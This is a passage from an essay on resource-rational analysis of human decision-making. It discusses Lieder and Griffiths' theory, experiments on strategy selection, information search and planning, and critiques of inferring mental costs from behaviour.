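where H is the set of heuristics a person's brain can carry out and u(result) is the utility of the judgment or decision that comes out. The cost depends on how long the heuristic takes (t), the mental resources it ties up (ρ) and what those resources could have earned elsewhere (λ). This is bounded optimality applied to people. In a second version of the formula, Lieder and Griffiths average over all the environments that fit what a person has had the chance to learn, so that people don't count as irrational for lacking information.

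They think evolution, childhood and later learning have mostly supplied good heuristics already, and that people simply use these rather than solving this equation before making a decision.

The method can explain behaviour that looks like an obvious mistake. Suppose one of two lamps lights up each round, the left one 70 per cent of the time, and a person wins by predicting which. Always predicting left wins 70 per cent of the rounds. People tend to predict left only about 70 per cent of the time, which wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent. Lieder and Griffiths describe an analysis by Vul and colleagues (2014), in which people decide by imagining what might happen. Someone who imagines a single round and bets on the result will predict left 70 per cent of the time. Imagining three rounds and betting on the majority would win 61 per cent, but it takes longer. If acting takes three seconds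 and imagining a round takes one, a person wins 0.145 times per second by imagining one round and 0.102 times per second by imagining three.

Vul and colleagues found that imagining one round is best whenever acting takes at most three times as long as imagining. Imagining more rounds is worthwhile when more is at stake, and people do choose the better option more often as the pay rises. But the explanation assumes that people work out each round afresh. Someone who had noticed that the left lamp usually wins could bet on it every time without imagining anything, which would be quicker and more accurate.

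### Choosing a strategy under time pressure

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), Payne, Bettman and Johnson used a computer simulation to find out which strategies suit which choices, then ran two experiments to see which strategies people used. They also developed Mouselab, a method that hides the payoffs in a grid of boxes. Participants open the boxes one at a time, so researchers can record what each person looks at, in what order, and when they stop. The table shows one such choice, between bets whose payoffs depend on the colour of a ball.

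| Ball | Probability | Bet A | Bet B | Bet C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Green | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Expected payoff | | 4.5 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Someone with enough time can open all nine boxes, calculate the expected payoffs and choose B. If there is time to open only three, a person who works through the bets one by one will see all of A's payoffs and none of B's or C's, while a person who compares the three bets only by their payoffs for the red ball will choose B.

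In the simulation, no heuristic did well under all conditions, but when time was short, several were clearly more accurate than the full calculation. In the experiments, people's strategies matched the efficient ones to a significant degree. Under time pressure, people looked at less information and tended to compare the options on one feature at a time instead of examining each option in full.

This shows that people adapt, but not that they adapt optimally. Payne and colleagues compared people with the best of a limited set of strategies, and better ones may exist outside it. A strict deadline also leaves people little choice, since anyone with time for only three boxes has to look at less.

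*When time is money* reports two experiments in which participants chose how long to think, and taking longer reduced what they could expect to earn. They generally adapted well, though less well when different features of a choice called for different adjustments. In particular, when time was costly, participants told to emphasise accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those told to save effort.

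Suppose a careful method finds a bet worth 7 in 40 seconds, a quick one finds a bet worth 6.5 in 10 seconds, and each second spent choosing reduces the payoff by 0.05. The careful method then yields 5 after the deduction, and the quick one yields 6. A participant who was told to be accurate and chose the careful method would earn less, but may not have been trying to maximise money. Icard notes that psychologists may stipulate the utilities in a task. If participants are pursuing something else, such as doing what the experimenter asked, their behaviour can fall short of the stipulated standard without being irrational.

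### Paying for information

Gabaix and Laibson (2005), in *Bounded Rationality and Directed Cognition*, tested a more exact account of how people decide what to think about next. In their "directed cognition" model, people choose their next mental operation by estimating the benefit of each option, without working out everything that might follow. The model explained choices in complex one-person games better than a model of a rational player who can think without effort or limit. That is a weak test, because the rational-player model is easy to outperform.

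Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Information Acquisition*, made a harder comparison, between the directed-cognition model and a fully rational model that accounts for the money or time needed to get information. In one experiment participants paid money for information, and in the other they had too little time to look at all of it. The directed-cognition model predicted the overall pattern of search in both. Where the two models' predictions clearly differed, those of the directed-cognition model were closer to what people did. Lieder and Griffiths add that this model correctly predicted people's suboptimal searches in a simple task of choosing among uncertain rewards.

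People therefore departed systematically from the optimal policy, as expected if they valued information partly by its immediate benefit. But the predictions concern totals over many participants, and groups using different rules could together produce the same totals.

People can also think for too long. In one standard task, they watch a display of moving dots, say whether more are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as possible. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, the next display appears a second after each answer, and people are right 80 per cent of the time after watching for one second and 88 per cent after two. They would earn 0.40 points per second by watching for one second and 0.29 by watching for two. Lieder and Griffiths report that people in such tasks gather more evidence than the best policy would, although researchers have often concluded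 that people think too little.

### Learning which strategy to use

Someone who knows several strategies still has to pick one. Lieder and Griffiths say that having a separate heuristic for every situation would take far too many mental resources, partly because choosing among them would be hard. Even a resource-rational person may therefore need a heuristic for deciding which heuristic to use.

For example, a shopkeeper might learn that a rough estimate is good enough for small orders, while exact arithmetic is worth the effort for large ones. A simpler learner would notice only which method had worked better overall and use it for every order. The shopkeeper has to learn how the value of each method depends on the problem, which takes more experience but leads to better choices.

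Lieder and Griffiths cite their own 2017 research as evidence that people come closer to the resource-rational standard as they gain experience in a new environment. But people could keep improving and still end up well short of the best policy.

Stronger evidence comes from a strategy that researchers derived before they knew that people used it, so they could not have tailored the theory to fit that behaviour. In 2017 Lieder and colleagues had a computer search for the best way to choose among bets like those in the table, when little is at stake and one outcome is much more likely than the rest. The answer was to open only the boxes for the most likely outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. Someone who wants at least 8 would open the red box for A, find 4, open the red box for B, find 9, and take B without looking at C. This strategy combines satisficing with Take The Best. A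 follow-up experiment confirmed that people use it specifically in the kind of problem for which it is best.

### Planning when each look ahead takes time

Planning is harder to study, because a person may consider many futures and then make a single move. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* extended Mouselab to planning by making participants click on a future position to find out what it was worth. Lieder and Griffiths report that in work of this kind, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, although only about 55 per cent of their planning steps matched the best strategy. The two figures are compatible because there are often several good places to look next.

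Four larger experiments followed in 2022. In the first, participants moved a cartoon spider through a web in three steps. Each stop was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability. Participants could click to reveal a stop's value before moving, but then had to wait three seconds before they could click again. The researchers treated the clicks as a metalevel decision process and computed the best policy for it.

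| Experiment | Participants | What the best policy does | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large values can be anywhere | 95 | Mostly looks further along the most promising route | Did so with about 82 per cent of clicks, against 52 per cent for random clicking |
| Large values are at the start of each route, at the end, or anywhere | 298 | Compares the first stops, follows one route to its end, or looks along the most promising route | Changed their order of search to suit the setting |
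| The same idea, but people can reveal any stop at any time | 291 | Starts from the end when the largest values are there | Did the same, but in the neutral setting searched forwards more than necessary |
| Planning a road trip with unknown hotel prices | 93 | Looks up whichever city is most useful to know about | Looked up cities in travelling order about 93 per cent of the time |

In the first experiment, participants earned 0.92 points per round less than the best policy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking, closing about 84 per cent of the gap between the two. This comparison measures how well people chose where to click, but not how well they chose when to stop. They were worse at deciding when to stop. The best policy stops mainly when the leading route is far enough ahead of the next best one. People took this lead into account, but less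 than they should have.

The researchers compared the best policy with the one-step rule and with 48 simpler models. Each simpler model combined one of three fixed search orders with a subset of four rules for cutting the search short, such as stopping at the first route that is good enough. The best policy predicted people's clicks better than any of these alternatives in seven of the eight settings, though in the last two experiments the researchers had improved its predictions by adding a tendency to search forwards. Without that addition, a simpler model predicted people's behaviour better in the road-trip task.

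Individual results are also less clear than the totals suggest. In the first experiment, the best policy most closely matched the behavior of 45 of the 95 participants, while a version of the rule "look along the most promising route" most closely matched that of 41. The simple rule earned almost as much as the best policy in that setting.

The one-step rule predicted behaviour poorly, whereas Gabaix and colleagues had success with a partly short-sighted model. Both the models and the tasks differ. In planning, one look is often not enough to decide which route to take, and the one-step rule fails in those cases. The experiments suggest that people look further ahead than the one-step rule allows, but don't always consider all the consequences of a search.

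### Costs inferred from behaviour

The researchers suggested that people searched forwards more than necessary because thinking about events out of order may take extra effort. This is plausible, and the fifth step of resource-rational analysis encourages researchers to look for such explanations. But it also brings back the objection that almost any behaviour is optimal if one can decide afterwards how much effort each kind of thinking takes.

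Suppose a participant in the spider task knows of a route worth 5 points. A second route is worth 0 apart from one stop that she hasn't revealed. Looking at that stop can change her choice only if it is worth 10. There is a one-in-four chance of that, and she would gain 5 points, so looking is worth 1.25 points on average. A researcher can conclude that avoiding the three-second wait is worth less than 1.25 points to her if she looks, and more if she doesn't. Either decision is therefore rational for some value she might place on avoiding the wait.

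A fixed penalty for looking cannot explain every pattern, however. If the known route were worth 0, looking would have a one-in-four chance of gaining 5 points and a one-in-four chance of gaining 10, so it would be worth 3.75 points. A participant who looks when looking is worth 1.25 points but refuses when it is worth 3.75 is not following the best policy for any fixed penalty. When researchers infer the penalty from how much people think, that amount is weak evidence about whether they are rational, but how their thinking changes between situations can count against the theory.

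In the 2022 experiments, the researchers estimated each participant's penalty for clicking from four-fifths of the data and used it to predict the rest. This guards against fitting chance variation, but it doesn't show that the penalty measures the value of time or effort, because someone who clicks rarely out of boredom would also get a high estimate.

An independent estimate would help. In the first experiment, participants earned an average of $3.93 for 22.5 minutes, or about $10.50 an hour. At that rate, three seconds are worth about 0.87 cents, or 1.7 points in the task. If the price inferred from someone's clicks were much higher or lower, a researcher would need another explanation for the difference and could then test it.

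In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs raised the general objection that researchers assume a shortage of time to explain decisions, a shortage of memory to explain forgetting and a shortage of attention to explain what people overlook, so the explanations may have nothing in common. They proposed assuming in every case the same kind of limit, on how much information the mind can transmit or store.

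Lieder and Griffiths reply that the mind does have different kinds of limit, such as limited time and limited memory. They agree that researchers should measure these limits independently wherever possible. Where researchers have to estimate a limit from behaviour, they should judge the model by how well it predicts other behaviour it was not designed to explain. This rule is sound, and the strategy for choosing bets is an example of such a prediction. But Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that mental limits are still difficult to measure, which can make their models hard to refute in practice.

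Theorists can also adjust their assumptions about the environment afterwards. In another commentary, Davis and Marcus pointed to failures of human memory that don't seem to be explained by limits on the brain's capacity. Lieder and Griffiths answer that memory may be adapted to problems that mattered during evolution, such as finding one's way and dealing with other people, rather than to memorising ten-digit numbers. They may be right, but without separate evidence about those earlier environments, one could use this reply to excuse a poor memory for almost anything.

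### From a good fit to a claim about rationality

How much these objections matter depends on what the theory is for. Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as thinking with strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources, which sounds like a standard for judging people. But in their reply to the commentaries, Lieder and Griffiths describe resource rationality mainly as a way to generate hypotheses. They agree with the commentator Rahnev that even successful predictions could show only that the assumption is useful, not that people are rational. They also say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

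Rough estimates of the time and effort that thinking takes are good enough for generating hypotheses with this method, since a bad hypothesis will fail when someone tests it. But Lieder and Griffiths say that a derived heuristic can serve as a standard for judging people's rationality only once researchers have established people's cognitive limits empirically. They also concede that researchers may be more likely to publish successful analyses than analyses of behaviour that seems hopelessly irrational, though Lieder and Griffiths have seen no evidence of this.

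Another objection is that people could not compute the policies they are supposed to follow. Lieder and Griffiths cite the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij for the point that the problems people are said to solve are often intractable to solve exactly. The spider task has more than four billion possible patterns of revealed values, and the best policy specifies what to do in each. Nobody could work through them all in a 25-round experiment.

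The usual answer is that people act as if they followed the policy, without computing it. But the same obstacle would apply to evolution and learning, which would have had to find the policy. Lieder and Griffiths reply that their theory never required people to make the optimal trade-off every time. Finding that trade-off is itself intractable, so a resource-rational person uses a rough method that does well on average, and will sometimes act too hastily or think too long.

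This is a good defence of the standard, but if people use a rough method, that method, rather than the optimal policy, explains their behaviour. The 2022 researchers acknowledge that they cannot explain how people come so close to the best policy. The one-step rule, an obvious candidate, failed. The remaining possibilities include simple rules that happen to do almost as well as the best policy in a particular setting, as the rule of following the most promising route did in the first experiment.

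People may also have learned these rules as habits. Participants in the planning experiments played many rounds of the same kind and saw their results at once. Someone who just repeated the kinds of click that had worked before could search in a good order without considering whether another look was worth the wait. But participants in the second and third experiments had to pass a quiz on where the largest values could be, so they may have reasoned from what they had been told. A researcher could separate the two explanations by announcing a change in where the large values are and examining only the first round afterwards. People who understand what makes a look useful should change their search at once, while people relying on habit would need several rounds.

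Lieder and Griffiths do not treat habit as a problem for their theory. They cite a 2016 study by Keramati and colleagues, which found that people mix habit with planning according to how much time they have. Habit matters more for procedural rationality in Doyle's sense. If habit explains the clicks, people are running a good program, but there is less reason to think they are making rational decisions about their own reasoning.

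### Practice, notes and tools

Researchers treat a person's mental limits as fixed when they derive the best heuristic, and Lieder and Griffiths say the analysis may need redoing if those limits change substantially. The experiments on planning and search therefore mostly test how well people use the capacity they have, and provide much less evidence about whether people make good decisions about enlarging it.

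In the spider task, every value a participant reveals stays on the screen, so nobody has to remember it. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how well people plan in their heads, where they could forget the first route while considering the second. The three-second wait is the same for everyone, and practice cannot shorten it. Any improvement over the rounds therefore comes from choosing better places to look or better moments to stop, not from thinking faster.

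Lieder and Griffiths report that Howes and colleagues (2016) could predict how many items people would choose to memorise rather than look up, based on the consequences of misremembering an item, the person's memory capacity and the time needed to look up what they had forgotten. A good filing system can make it rational to memorise less because it shortens the lookup time. Suppose memorising a door code takes five seconds and someone will need it three times. If looking it up in a note takes one second each time, they should rely on the note, but if it takes ten seconds, they should memorise the code.

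Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, treats the brain's processing power as fixed but describes many ways people get around this limit. One is to learn better methods. A computer can solve a Rubik's cube from any starting position in at most 20 moves by using a huge table of solutions. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but they rely on only a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences and on intermediate goals, such as completing one side. In Doyle's terms, a solver who has learned these methods has relaxed an organisational limitation.

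People can also extend what they are able to do by sharing the work. Writing lets them use what others learned in earlier lifetimes, and the division of labour lets each person learn more about a narrower subject. Griffiths sees scientific journals and modern corporations as products of the same need to go beyond what one person can do. These examples show that people can extend their abilities, but not that they choose the best time or method for doing so.

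Lieder and Griffiths also use their theory to suggest how to improve people's reasoning. Past attempts have usually taught the rules of logic and probability. Lieder and Griffiths would instead teach simple heuristics that make good use of limited resources, or provide tools such as navigation systems and decision aids. The right choice depends on what is holding a person back. If tests show that someone's main difficulty is a small verbal memory, training that memory might help, whereas someone with a good memory and a poor strategy needs a better strategy. A method designed for a person who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for one who can hold only four. When Lieder and Griffiths wrote, researchers had tested their automatic methods for finding and teaching heuristics only on laboratory tasks with a simple and fully known structure.

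A small change to the spider task would test whether people are good at deciding to relax a limit. Suppose a participant expects to make 200 clicks, and the researcher infers from her behaviour that she would give up 1.5 points to avoid each three-second wait. Before the first round, the researcher offers to cut the wait to one second in exchange for a fixed number of points. If the points she would give up are proportional to the length of the wait, the shorter wait is worth one point per click to her, so she should accept if the researcher asks for fewer than 200 points. She should even accept somewhat more than 200, because shorter waits would make some extra clicks worthwhile.
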